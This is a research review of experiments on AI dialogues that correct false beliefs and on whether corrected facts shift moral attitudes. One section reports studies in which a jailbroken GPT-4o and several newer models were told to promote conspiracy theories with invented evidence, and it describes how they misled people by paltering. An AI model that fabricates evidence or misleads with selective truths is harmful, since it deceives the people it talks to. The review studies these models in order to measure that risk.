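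A source's reputation still affects how much its evidence persuades people. In the 2024 experiments, the dialogue had a larger effect on people who trusted AI and institutions more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive to people who saw it as politically biased. Evidence is no weaker because its source seems biased, though people may be right to discount such a source. No experiment has completely isolated the effect of the evidence.

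Hopkins and colleagues also compared two ways of tailoring an argument. One version of their AI fitted its information to the person's claims about the election, and the other fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claims, with no significant difference between them. This slightly supports correction, because it suggests that an AI can change a factual belief without appealing to the person's values.

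### Correcting beliefs before the facts are known

Classic conspiracy theories are easy to argue against in one respect, because people have been collecting evidence against them for decades. Ruth's belief about deterrence is harder to argue against because the research on it is inconclusive.

Two experiments on breaking news come closer to her case. The first, described in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, took place in the days after someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. The second followed the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the two experiments included 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about these events.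 In one of three conditions, participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini. Other participants read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and their sources, and the rest talked to an AI about cats and dogs.

The dialogue lowered people's confidence in their theories by about 7 points compared with the control group, roughly half the effect on the older theories. It was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet, so the fact sheet must have moved people by little more than a point. The dialogue could respond to what people wrote, and a conversation is harder to skim than a page. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

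When investigators had established little, the AI mostly warned people against jumping to conclusions and asked them to question their own evidence, but when they knew more, it challenged the claims with facts. Pointing out that someone's evidence is weak also seems to work, though less strongly, which complicates the finding that counterevidence is essential. An assistant could take the same approach with Ruth by explaining why the studies of executions can't support her confidence.

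The researchers also tested whether this caution carried over to a new event. After the second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing in a cover-up. A similar follow-up after Kirk's murder gave less conclusive results. Together, these results are not enough to show that a single conversation makes people more careful in general.

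### How long corrected beliefs last

Two months is a long time for the effects of an eight-minute conversation to last. By comparison, the effect of "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it, shrank within a week in one experiment (WashU, 2026). Researchers gave some of 4,293 registered voters a short AI-written warning before they read a misleading article about election fraud. The warning initially lowered confidence in the false claim by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale.

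Costello, Pennycook and Rand say their effect lasted because participants had thought seriously about the arguments. Psychologists have found that people keep opinions they reason their way into for longer than opinions they pick up from superficial cues. But the persuasive AIs that Hackenburg and colleagues tested on British policy proposals also worked by giving people information, and 85 per cent of their effect had gone five to ten months later.

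Several differences could account for this. The American participants gave their own evidence and the AI responded to it, whereas the British participants heard a case for a policy they may never have thought about. Beliefs about what happened may also last longer than attitudes to a policy, because people keep hearing new arguments about policy. The simplest explanation is that Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer. The 2024 study last followed up at two months, so nobody knows what its participants believed after ten months.

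A change in someone's moral view may or may not outlast the change in factual belief that led to it. Suppose Ruth stops believing that executions deter crime, writes a letter opposing them, and later drifts back to her old belief. She may then support executions again, or she may keep opposing them for other reasons. Experiments that measure only the factual belief can't show which happened.

### An AI that argues for the conspiracy theory

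In most of these experiments the AI argued for the better-supported side, and people changed their minds when they saw evidence. To test whether the truth persuaded them, researchers have to make the AI argue for the other side.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so that arguments for and against it would start from the same level of belief. An AI with permission to invent evidence then argued against the theory ("debunking") or in favour of it ("bunking"), and the participant rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

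The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had "jailbroken", meaning they trained it further to remove its safeguards. Among 1,092 people, debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points and bunking raised it by 13.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's and thought it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after bunking than after debunking.

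Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. Debunking moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7 per cent that far. It seems that the AI persuaded many people that a false theory might have some truth to it, but was better at persuading people to abandon one entirely.

For ethical reasons, the researchers afterwards told everyone in the bunking group that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards intact. It promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively, and the correction again left people more sceptical than at the outset.

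These reversals show that an AI can correct false beliefs that another AI has just created. They don't show that accurate arguments would persuade people more than misleading ones under equal conditions, because in all four experiments the correction came second, along with the news that the first AI had lied.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.6. This was partly because in about 15 per cent of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Even when the model did argue for the theory, bunking had only 64 per cent of its previous effect.

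The fourth experiment tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them complied nearly every time they were told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 complied in 21 per cent of the bunking conversations, refused in 16 per cent, and argued against the theory in 62 per cent. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points.

| Model | Bunking claims that were false | Effect of bunking on belief | Effect of debunking on belief |
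|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, jailbroken | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The percentages of false claims come from a fallible AI model with web access, so small differences between them mean little. The models being compared all date from early 2026 or before, and the companies have since released newer ones. Still, the differences between the models show that developers can make a model very hard to turn into a promoter of falsehoods, and that most developers had not done so.

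### How persuasiveness relates to accuracy

Among the three newer models that complied, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, even though its share of false claims was about half that of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. One might expect the opposite, because a model that lies can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. Three models are too few to show a trend, but the result suggests that lying isn't necessary to persuade. In the experiments with GPT-4o, bunking also worked in the most accurate quarter of conversations, raising belief by about 11 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the third.

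Costello and colleagues think the models were paltering, the psychologists' term for misleading people with true statements. For example, someone defending the theory that aircraft trails contain mind-altering chemicals can truthfully say that the CIA once drugged people without their knowledge. Each sentence would pass a fact-check, and the listener draws the false conclusion herself. The critics who complained about emphasis described this possibility, and these experiments provide the best evidence that it happens. They also show the limits of paltering, since the model persuaded people much less when it had to stick to accurate claims.

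An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is consistent with the pattern among the newer models, because pushing a model to produce as many persuasive claims as possible may lead to more errors even if the errors aren't what persuades people. Listeners seem to respond to how much relevant evidence there appears to be, and they can hardly check it during the conversation.

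Some simple arithmetic shows how much then depends on the AI. Suppose it argues for the true side of a question in a share p of its conversations and moves undecided people by d points towards whichever side it takes. On average they move

(2p − 1) × d

points towards the truth. If d is 12 and the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, people gain 10.8 points. If it is right 60 per cent of the time they gain 2.4, and if it is right half the time they gain nothing. The listeners' own judgement adds nothing in this model, because they respond equally to both sides.

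If the AI is instructed to be accurate, people move 11.0 points when it argues for the true side and only 4.6 when it argues for the false one. Where p is the share of conversations in which it argues for the true side, the average movement toward the truth becomes 11.0p − 4.6(1 − p), which stays above zero unless the AI argues for the false side in more than 70 per cent of conversations. Even an AI that picked its side at random would therefore leave people slightly better informed on average. This calculation treats the debunking side as the true one throughout, which was nearly always the case.

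The advantage for truth was much clearer in what people said they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After bunking, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 4 to 9 points with the three compliant models, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may privately half-believe a theory but not want to embarrass themselves by repeating it. Participants didn't post anything, so these results show only their intentions.

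### What the experiments mean for each side

These studies give defenders of correction a good deal of support. People give up beliefs when they see specific evidence against them, including beliefs that psychologists thought evidence couldn't change, and they do so even when they know what the AI is trying to do. The change lasts at least two months. The mother who is sure that spanking teaches her children to behave may be more open to evidence than she seems.

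But the defenders can no longer treat a change of mind as a sign that the correction was sound. Ruth might find an argument detailed, informative and fair, and change her mind after thinking about it, even if half of it was invented. So the defenders can't rely on her response to the AI to support their first premise, that the belief they are correcting is false. In practice, that premise comes from the developer who trained the model and from whoever wrote its instructions.

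Critics will see this as confirmation that the people behind the AI decide what everyone else believes. Their argument is strongest for a model that follows any instructions, like three of the four newer ones. It is weaker for a model like GPT-5.2, which mostly argued for the better-supported side whatever its instructions. Such a model limits the charity that wants to deceive Ruth, but it gives more influence to the company that decided how the model should behave. The researchers told the models to mislead people, so the experiments don't measure how often an ordinary assistant misleads a user who simply asks it a question.

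Costello and colleagues also deliberately chose undecided participants, so they can't say whether an AI could talk a confident sceptic into a conspiracy theory as readily as it talks a believer out of one. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while those who used it often were harder to move. If experience with AI makes people more resistant, AI's influence might decline as more people get used to it. It's equally possible that resistant people use it more.

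A better test of whether truth has an advantage would give the same people an honest and a misleading dialogue, in random order and without telling them which was which, and ask what they believe a year later. Accurate beliefs might last longer because people keep coming across supporting evidence in the news or from friends, while invented evidence gets no such support. If so, the equal shifts after a single conversation would understate the advantage of truth. The test should also include beliefs like Ruth's, where most people never come across any evidence after the conversation and a false impression could last as long as a true one.

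## Whether corrected facts change moral attitudes

Suppose an assistant convinces Ruth that nobody has shown that executions deter murder, and she still remembers this a year later. Sceptics expect her to go on supporting the death penalty. They think people are fairly willing to accept a factual correction but tend to keep the attitude that the mistaken belief seemed to support. If they are right, correcting factual errors does little to improve anyone's moral views, and a charity or company that tried to steer people's values by choosing which errors to correct would also achieve little.

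Sceptics claim that most people are more like Ruth's neighbour, who believes that murderers deserve to die, than like someone who supports the death penalty only as a deterrent. They can hold this view without thinking that people are irrational. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments without AI, in which researchers tell a random group of participants a correct fact and then compare that group's opinions with those of the other participants.

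### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

Many of these experiments concern immigration, because people's estimates of it are far off. In one survey, Americans guessed on average that 28 per cent of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12 per cent. Somebody who wants less immigration might be relying on the inflated number, and if so, learning the correct one should soften her view.

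Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years. Typically, they told a random group of respondents about a news story reporting the Census Bureau's estimate that about 12 in every 100 people in the United States were immigrants, and asked if they had heard it. This gave people the figure without openly contradicting them. In some versions, respondents guessed the figure first, so they could see how wrong they had been.

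People did take in the figure. The average estimate fell by 6 points among those who read the story and by 11 points among those whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected. But people's views on whether immigration was harmful or should be reduced didn't move in any consistent direction, as Sides explained on the website Good Authority.

In a 2016 draft of the paper, Hopkins and colleagues reported four experiments that measured attitudes on a scale from 1 (increase legal immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people who guessed and then saw the correct figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for people who only guessed, so the correction seemed to increase hostility to immigration. In 2008, people who read the figure without guessing averaged 3.53, compared with 3.83 for people who only guessed, so the figure seemed to reduce hostility. Two surveys in 2010 tested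 both methods again and found small, inconsistent differences. The correction also worked no better on people who had overestimated the most, and giving people a figure for their own ZIP code made no difference. Either of the first two experiments alone could have led to a confident but probably mistaken conclusion.

Fact-checks of politicians show a similar pattern. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) used Donald Trump's speech at the 2016 Republican convention, which described rising crime. Some participants read a news article about the speech, and others read the same article with FBI statistics showing a long fall in violent crime. On a five-point scale of whether crime had gone up, Trump's supporters in one sample averaged 4.17 without the statistics and 3.31 with them. Even when the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman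 dismissing the FBI's figures, they averaged about 3.6. Yet the fact-check had no significant effect on how favourably they saw Trump.

In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked people to watch the first presidential debate and surveyed them as soon as it ended. Some read a correction of Trump's claim about job losses in Michigan and Ohio. His supporters' beliefs about unemployment became more accurate, and improved slightly more than those of Hillary Clinton's supporters. Five days later, Trump's supporters were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but as likely as before to vote for him.

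Trump's supporters in the first experiment moved their beliefs closer to the FBI figures, but they also rated the article with those figures as less accurate and less fair than the article without them. Some came to trust federal crime statistics less.

These results are strong evidence that people can accept an unwelcome fact without changing which candidate they support. They are weaker evidence about moral judgments, because a vote depends on many considerations. It would be odd for someone who prefers Trump for his views on judges, trade and abortion to abandon him over a claim about the crime rate, especially if she already assumed that politicians exaggerate.

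### Why attitudes can stay where they are

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that attitudes to immigration shape people's estimates of how many immigrants there are, rather than the reverse, as is usually assumed. People may dislike immigration for other reasons and give pollsters a high number because it fits how they feel. This would explain why people who overestimate immigration are more opposed to it, and why correcting their estimates doesn't reduce their opposition.

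People whose moral view does start from a factual belief may also replace that belief with another when they give it up. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and again found only a muted effect on attitudes. A person shifts the goalposts when she accepts that immigrants cost less than she thought and then objects to something else, such as their effect on wages. Ruth would be doing this if she took up retribution only after losing the argument about deterrence.

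A correction can also draw attention to the subject. Barrera, Guriev and colleagues studied this during the 2017 French presidential election (*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, 2020). They recruited 2,480 people of voting age in five regions where the far right was traditionally strong and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. Another read official facts on the same points, a third read her statements followed by the facts, and a control group read nothing.

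Le Pen's statements raised the share who intended to vote for her by 5 percentage points, and adding the facts did not reduce this increase. Yet most people who saw the official figures learned them, whether or not they had read Le Pen first, and trusted them far more than hers. People who read only the facts were no less likely to vote for her than the control group.

Barrera and colleagues think that presenting the facts had two opposite effects on support for Le Pen. The facts corrected voters who had thought the refugee situation worse than it was, which should have reduced her support, but they also reminded everyone of immigration, the issue on which she campaigned. Among voters with similar factual beliefs, those who had read the facts were more likely to support her than those in the control group. This comparison is less secure than the main results because the researchers measured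 factual beliefs after people had read the texts, and someone who still gets a number wrong after seeing it probably differs in other ways from someone who never saw it. In a 2018 draft they called the greater salience of immigration the main channel, but in the published abstract they say only that it can explain at least part of the effect.

This matters to critics of AI correction because it means a correction can influence people even when it fails to change their moral attitudes. An assistant that corrects a user's figures about refugees also spends several minutes discussing refugees with him. If he then gives immigration more weight when he votes, the conversation has influenced him, even though the corrected fact hasn't changed his mind in the way supporters of AI correction hoped.

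### Facts that changed some people's views

Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, thought that earlier experiments had corrected the wrong fact, because people may care less about how many immigrants there are than about what they are like. They asked 1,193 Americans in one experiment and 802 in another to estimate five figures: the share of immigrants in the population, the share of undocumented immigrants, and the percentages of immigrants who were unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Half of the participants then saw the correct answers next to their own guesses, which were usually too high.

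The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Positive numbers mean a friendlier view of immigrants.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment | Second experiment, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the subjects of the five figures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| General beliefs about immigrants | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Views on immigration policy | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

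The effect was largest on beliefs close to the five figures and smallest on policy views, where neither immediate effect was statistically significant. The policy effect was significant four weeks later, but not significantly larger than the immediate one. The information had no effect on whether people signed a petition to the White House for more green cards. It had no significant effect on donations to a pro-immigrant charity in the first experiment, but increased them by 42 cents, or 36 per cent, in the second.

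The results differed by party. In the two experiments combined, Democrats' views on policy hardly moved, while Republicans became friendlier by about 0.16 standard deviations and people who supported neither party by about 0.24. Republicans moved more than Democrats even though theories of motivated reasoning, in which people protect their existing opinions, predict that Republicans would resist this information most. They had begun with more negative views, so the correct figures surprised them more and they had more room to move.

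Grigorieff and colleagues also analysed a survey experiment, run in 2010 and 2014 in the United States and a dozen other countries, in which people learned only the true size of the immigrant population. They became less likely to say that there were too many immigrants, but they didn't worry less about immigration or favour different policies. Right-wing respondents' policy views changed no more than anyone else's.

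The two successful experiments gave people five facts, while the unsuccessful ones usually gave them one. This difference may matter more than whether the facts were about what immigrants are like or how many there are. The welfare figures in Rovelo and colleagues' experiment were about what immigrants are like, and they had little effect. Perhaps an attitude that rests on several beliefs changes only after several of them are corrected. If so, AI would have an advantage, because it can go through someone's reasons one by one for as long as she is willing to talk.

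### An AI dialogue about antisemitic beliefs

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, is the closest test with AI. It examined whether correcting a false belief about Jews would also make people think better of Jews. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier debunking experiments, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research (ADL, 2025).

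They began by asking American adults how favourably they saw Jews and ten other religious and ethnic groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then asked how likely various conspiracy theories were to be true, including six about Jews, for instance that families like the Rothschilds manipulate world events. About half of the sample rated at least one of these six above the midpoint. These 1,224 people explained their belief in their own words, and an AI summarised it as a statement for them to rate. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

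- The debunking group talked about their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. The researchers had told it to make the strongest case it could against the theory and to focus on facts rather than scolding.
- The control group talked to the same model about working from home.
- The minimal-treatment group had the conversation about working from home and then read a message. It told them that an AI had evaluated their belief and concluded that it was a conspiracy theory, and that such theories are dangerous. The message gave no evidence.

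Everyone then rated their belief and the eleven groups again.

The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group and 9.3 points compared with the minimal-treatment group. This is about as large as the effect on ordinary conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiments. The dialogue lowered belief in all six theories and worked about equally well for both parties, though somewhat less well for the most conspiratorial and most antisemitic participants.

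Overall, favourability towards Jews rose by 0.95 points more after the dialogue than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on people's initial attitudes. Among the 266 participants who had rated Jews below 50, the dialogue raised favourability by 7.33 points compared with the control group and by 6.07 compared with the minimal-treatment group.

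These 266 people were about 22 per cent of the sample, so most participants believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory without rating Jews unfavourably. Their false belief apparently wasn't supporting a hostile attitude, or at least not one they would admit to. A 7.33-point rise among 22 per cent of people raises the overall average by about 1.6 points. The overall rise was only 0.95, so everyone else's average rating must have changed by less than a point, and any change was downwards.

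The minimal-treatment group helps rule out the possibility that participants merely gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People in that group knew the researchers disapproved of their theory, but lowered their belief by only about 4 points more than the control group did. If politeness had caused the whole effect, they should have changed as much as the people who had the dialogue.

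The comparison is less decisive for favourability. Rabb and colleagues say in one place that the message called the belief antisemitic, but in describing their method they mention only a dangerous conspiracy. If the message didn't mention antisemitism, it gave people less of a hint about how they should rate Jews. The dialogue might also have raised favourability in some way other than weakening the false belief. For example, while explaining why a theory about Jewish bankers was wrong, the AI may have mentioned how such theories led to massacres, which could make people more sympathetic to Jews whatever they concluded about the bankers.

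Rabb and colleagues conclude that conspiracy beliefs are one cause of prejudice against Jews. Their results fit that conclusion, but they randomised only who had the dialogue, and it could have increased participants' warmth towards Jews in ways other than by weakening those beliefs. They also measured favourability, which is an attitude towards a group, and didn't ask for moral judgements, such as whether an employer may refuse to hire Jews.

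### Whether the warmer attitude lasted

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants came back. In the debunking group, average confidence in the theory had fallen from 82.3 before the dialogue to 67.4 just after it, and was now 70.3, so about four-fifths of the drop remained. But confidence had also fallen in the control group by then, as often happens when researchers select people for their high ratings and ask them again. The gap between the groups had therefore shrunk by more than the 2.9-point rise in the debunking group.

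To estimate how much of the effect remained, Rabb and colleagues used a method from a study of voters by some of the same researchers. They measured how well each person's change right after the experiment predicted that person's change a month later, allowing for the starting rating. A result of 1 would mean that the effect hadn't faded, and 0 that it had vanished. They found 0.49 for belief in the theory and 0.53 for favourability among people who had begun unfavourable, which they took to mean that about half of each change remained.

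They also ran a simpler test comparing the groups' ratings at the follow-up. In this test, the dialogue still had a significant effect on belief, but not on favourability among people who had started out unfavourable.

The simpler test is easier to trust, because the first method can indicate persistence where there is none. Suppose the dialogue does nothing and each rating is a person's settled attitude plus random error. The second rating will still help predict the third, because both reflect the same attitude. If two such ratings correlate at 0.8, about what Grigorieff and colleagues found in their control group over four weeks, the method gives about 0.44 rather than 0. The figure would be different for people selected for their low ratings. The researchers refer to simulations that support the method, but 0.53 alone doesn't show that the dialogue had a lasting effect on attitudes.

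The simpler test could also have missed a real effect. The 266 people were split into three groups, and if they returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 65 were left in each. If half of the original 7.33 points had lasted, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. So there is good evidence that the change in factual belief lasted, but the evidence on the attitude is inconclusive.

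### AI dialogues about voting and climate change

The method came from *Persuading voters using human-AI dialogues*, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The dialogues moved voters' preferences towards that candidate more than television-style advertisements usually do. By contrast, Nyhan and colleagues found that a fact-check of Trump did not change his supporters' votes.

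The results probably differ because the researchers had different aims. Nyhan and colleagues corrected one claim and checked whether people's votes changed, whereas the AI models argued directly about whom to vote for and could discuss whatever the voter cared about. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Factual claims can therefore change political choices, but people who change their vote after such a conversation haven't necessarily had an error corrected, and some may have acquired new ones.

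Climate change would be a better test of transfer, because accepting the science and supporting action against warming are separate steps. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, lists a working paper by the team on using AI dialogues against both climate scepticism and inaction. Someone who comes to accept that people are warming the planet may still oppose a carbon tax because she thinks it would hurt the poor or that other countries wouldn't follow. An assistant that had only explained the greenhouse effect wouldn't have addressed those factual beliefs.

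### When a belief carries the verdict

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because people's attitudes depended more on some of the corrected beliefs than on others. Attitudes probably depended very little on the census figure. Beliefs about crime, unemployment and language mattered more to Republicans' attitudes than to Democrats', and the minority who disliked Jews may have done so in good part because they believed a conspiracy theory. Correcting a belief should change an attitude that depends on it, but should have little effect when the belief is one reason among several or an afterthought.

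A simple formula makes this more precise. Let b be someone's confidence in a factual belief, from 0 to 100, and let w be the number of points by which her attitude moves for each point of b. Everything else that supports the attitude, including her other beliefs and her fundamental values, goes into v. Then

attitude = v + w × b,

and a correction that lowers b by some amount lowers the attitude by w times that amount.

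If Ruth's support for the death penalty rests entirely on deterrence, w might be 1. A dialogue as effective as the one about antisemitic theories would lower her belief in deterrence by about 13 points and her support by the same amount. If her support began at 85 out of 100, it would fall to 72. Transfer would be complete, but she would still sign her letter in favour of executions. If deterrence is only a small part of her neighbour's case and his w is 0.1, his support would fall by 1.3 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. So an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that a correction failed to transfer, unless the correction was large.

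If the dialogue affected attitudes only through the belief, the same formula gives a rough estimate of w in Rabb and colleagues' experiment. Across the whole sample, favourability rose by 0.95 points while belief fell by 13.1, so w is about 0.07 in size. Among the 266 participants who began unfavourable, it is at least 0.56, since their belief probably fell by a little less than the average. An overall average can hide a group for whom the belief mattered a lot. If one supporter in five had a w of 1 and the rest had a w of 0, a 13-point correction would move average support by only 2.6 points. Sceptics could read that as a muted effect, while defenders could say the correction carried over fully to the attitudes of people whose view was based on a mistake.

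The older findings about the death penalty are consistent with this. Many supporters never believed in deterrence, so they had no such belief to correct, but the drop in support that Zeisel and Gallup found suggests that a sizeable minority supported the death penalty because they believed it was a deterrent.

The formula leaves out several things that can stop transfer even when w is large. People who already hold a friendly attitude have little room to become friendlier. A person can take up a new reason as she gives up the old one, so that v rises while b falls. The correction can also make the whole subject seem more important, as it may have done for Le Pen's voters. Finally, the effect weakens with each further step from the corrected fact, and most moral judgments about immigration or punishment are several steps from any single statistic. In the French experiment, the official facts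 reduced Le Pen's effect on the belief that refugees came for economic reasons from 13 percentage points to 7, but had no effect on the vote.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these experiments first measured how much each person's verdict depended on the belief being corrected. A researcher could ask supporters of a practice such as the death penalty for their reasons, and then ask what they would think of the practice if each factual reason turned out to be false. Wainryb's participants were able to answer questions like that about spanking. Some people will misjudge their own reasons, so the researcher should treat the answers as predictions to test.

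The next step would be to assign these people at random to four groups. In the first, an AI would correct a false belief that the person had said was decisive. In the second, it would correct a false belief about the same practice that the person had said didn't matter to them, such as a wrong figure for the cost of an execution. The third group would talk with the AI about something else, and the fourth would be told only that the researchers considered their belief false. All the dialogues would match in length and tone. Everyone would rate the belief and their moral verdict beforehand, immediately afterwards, a month later and a year later. They would also do something with a small cost, such as choosing whether to give part of a bonus to a campaign for or against the practice.

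To detect an attitude effect the size of the one Rabb and colleagues hoped to find at their follow-up, a study would need about 300 people per group at the final survey, and probably 500 or more per group at the start. That is large but feasible, since Hewitt and colleagues recruited more than 4,000 people for DeliberationBench.

If people changed their moral verdicts mainly when the AI corrected the decisive belief, and by roughly as much as people had predicted, corrected facts would be changing verdicts as defenders of correction assume. If people changed their verdicts just as much when the AI corrected a belief that didn't matter, something else in the conversation must have caused the change, and the critics would have good reason to worry. If people largely gave up the decisive belief and kept doubting it for a year but still didn't change their verdict, the sceptics would be right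 about them.

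## Testing whether a correction left a person's values untouched

Suppose Ruth talks to an assistant about deterrence and afterwards supports the death penalty much less. Her new verdict alone can't show whether she applied her old values to a new fact or came to care about different things. But a researcher who had asked her the right questions beforehand could work out how far the new fact alone should have moved her and check whether she moved that far. This is the fact-dependence test, which compares the verdict a person reaches after a correction with the one her prior values predict from the corrected facts.

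### The test step by step

1. Before the conversation, Ruth says how likely she thinks it is that executions prevent murders that long prison sentences would not. Her answer, p, is a number from 0 to 1, which philosophers call her credence in the claim.
2. She rates from 0 to 100 how strongly she would support the death penalty if the claim were true. This is V1.
3. She gives the same rating for the case in which the claim is false. This is V0.
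4. The assistant corrects her belief.
5. She states her new credence and rates how strongly she supports the death penalty now.

The researcher puts the new credence into the formula

predicted verdict = p × V1 + (1 − p) × V0

and compares the result with the verdict Ruth actually gives. The formula averages her two conditional verdicts and gives more weight to the one she thinks more likely to apply. Any gap between prediction and observation is the part of her verdict that the fact doesn't explain.

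In an invented example, Ruth's V1 is 80, her V0 is 40 and her credence is 0.8, so the formula gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72. After the conversation her credence is 0.3, and the prediction falls to 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52. If she now rates her support at 35, it has fallen 37 points from 72. The change in her credence accounts for 20 of those points, a little over half, and the other 17 remain unexplained.

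The researcher should also ask for Ruth's actual verdict at the start, because the formula may not fit her even before the correction. If she had begun at 76, the formula would already have been 4 points off. It would then be fairer to compare the predicted change with the actual one. The formula predicts a fall of 20 points and her verdict fell by 41, so 21 points are unexplained.

Ruth's own answers supply the numbers for the earlier transfer formula, attitude = v + w × b. V0 is her v, and the difference between V1 and V0, divided by 100, is her w, which is 0.4. Her neighbour, who thinks that murderers deserve to die, might give 90 for both conditional verdicts. His w would then be zero, so if a conversation about deterrence changed his attitude, something other than his belief about deterrence caused the change.

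It also helps to ask for the conditional verdicts again after the correction. Suppose Ruth now says that she would support the death penalty at 55 if executions deter and 25 if they don't. With a credence of 0.3, those numbers predict 34, close to the 35 she gave. So the gap arose because she had become less supportive whether or not executions deter. She may have come to care less about what murderers deserve. Or the assistant may have told her how often courts convict innocent people, which could also lower her conditional verdicts because they depend on everything else she believes. A gap therefore shows that something besides the corrected claim changed her view, but it need not have been a change in her values.

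### How to ask for conditional verdicts

Pollsters often ask whether a piece of news makes people more or less likely to support a candidate or policy. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that this wording exaggerates how much people's views change. In a 2017 poll of Alabama voters, 29 per cent said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Most of them probably meant they supported him anyway.

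Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their attitude in each state of the world, then subtracting one answer from the other. They asked about 4,000 Americans how strongly they supported impeaching Donald Trump over his dealings with Ukraine, and then how they would have answered if they hadn't known about those dealings. The two answers differed by 0.16 points on average on a seven-point scale, and 72 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. When the researchers checked the method against randomised experiments, it was clearly better than the usual question. But people were still sometimes wrong about what they would have thought, and V1 and V0 are guesses of the same kind.

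People seem to find it easy to say what they would think if the facts were different, and some say their view would change a lot. According to *Policy Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to raise the minimum wage, but only 40 per cent would do so if it meant fewer jobs for low-paid workers.

### What people predict and what they do

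It's one thing to say that a fact would change your mind, and another to change it. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, compared the two in a survey experiment with 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including climate change, gun control, taxes on the rich and police shootings. Each person first guessed a relevant figure. For one issue, it was the murder rate in the two largest cities with Republican mayors, given that the rate in the two largest with Democratic mayors was 6.7 per 100,000. Then, issue by issue, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

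- The control group simply gave their opinions, for instance on whether Democratic mayors' policies lead to crime.
- The information group learned the true figure, which was 13.5 for the Republican cities, and then gave their opinions.
- The hypothetical group said what they would think if they learned that the figure was 13.5, without being told whether it was. They answered the same question for two other figures as well.

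People in the hypothetical group gave opinions well away from those of the control group, so V1 and V0 were far apart. But people in the information group, who had actually learned the fact, gave opinions that the researchers couldn't distinguish from the control group's.

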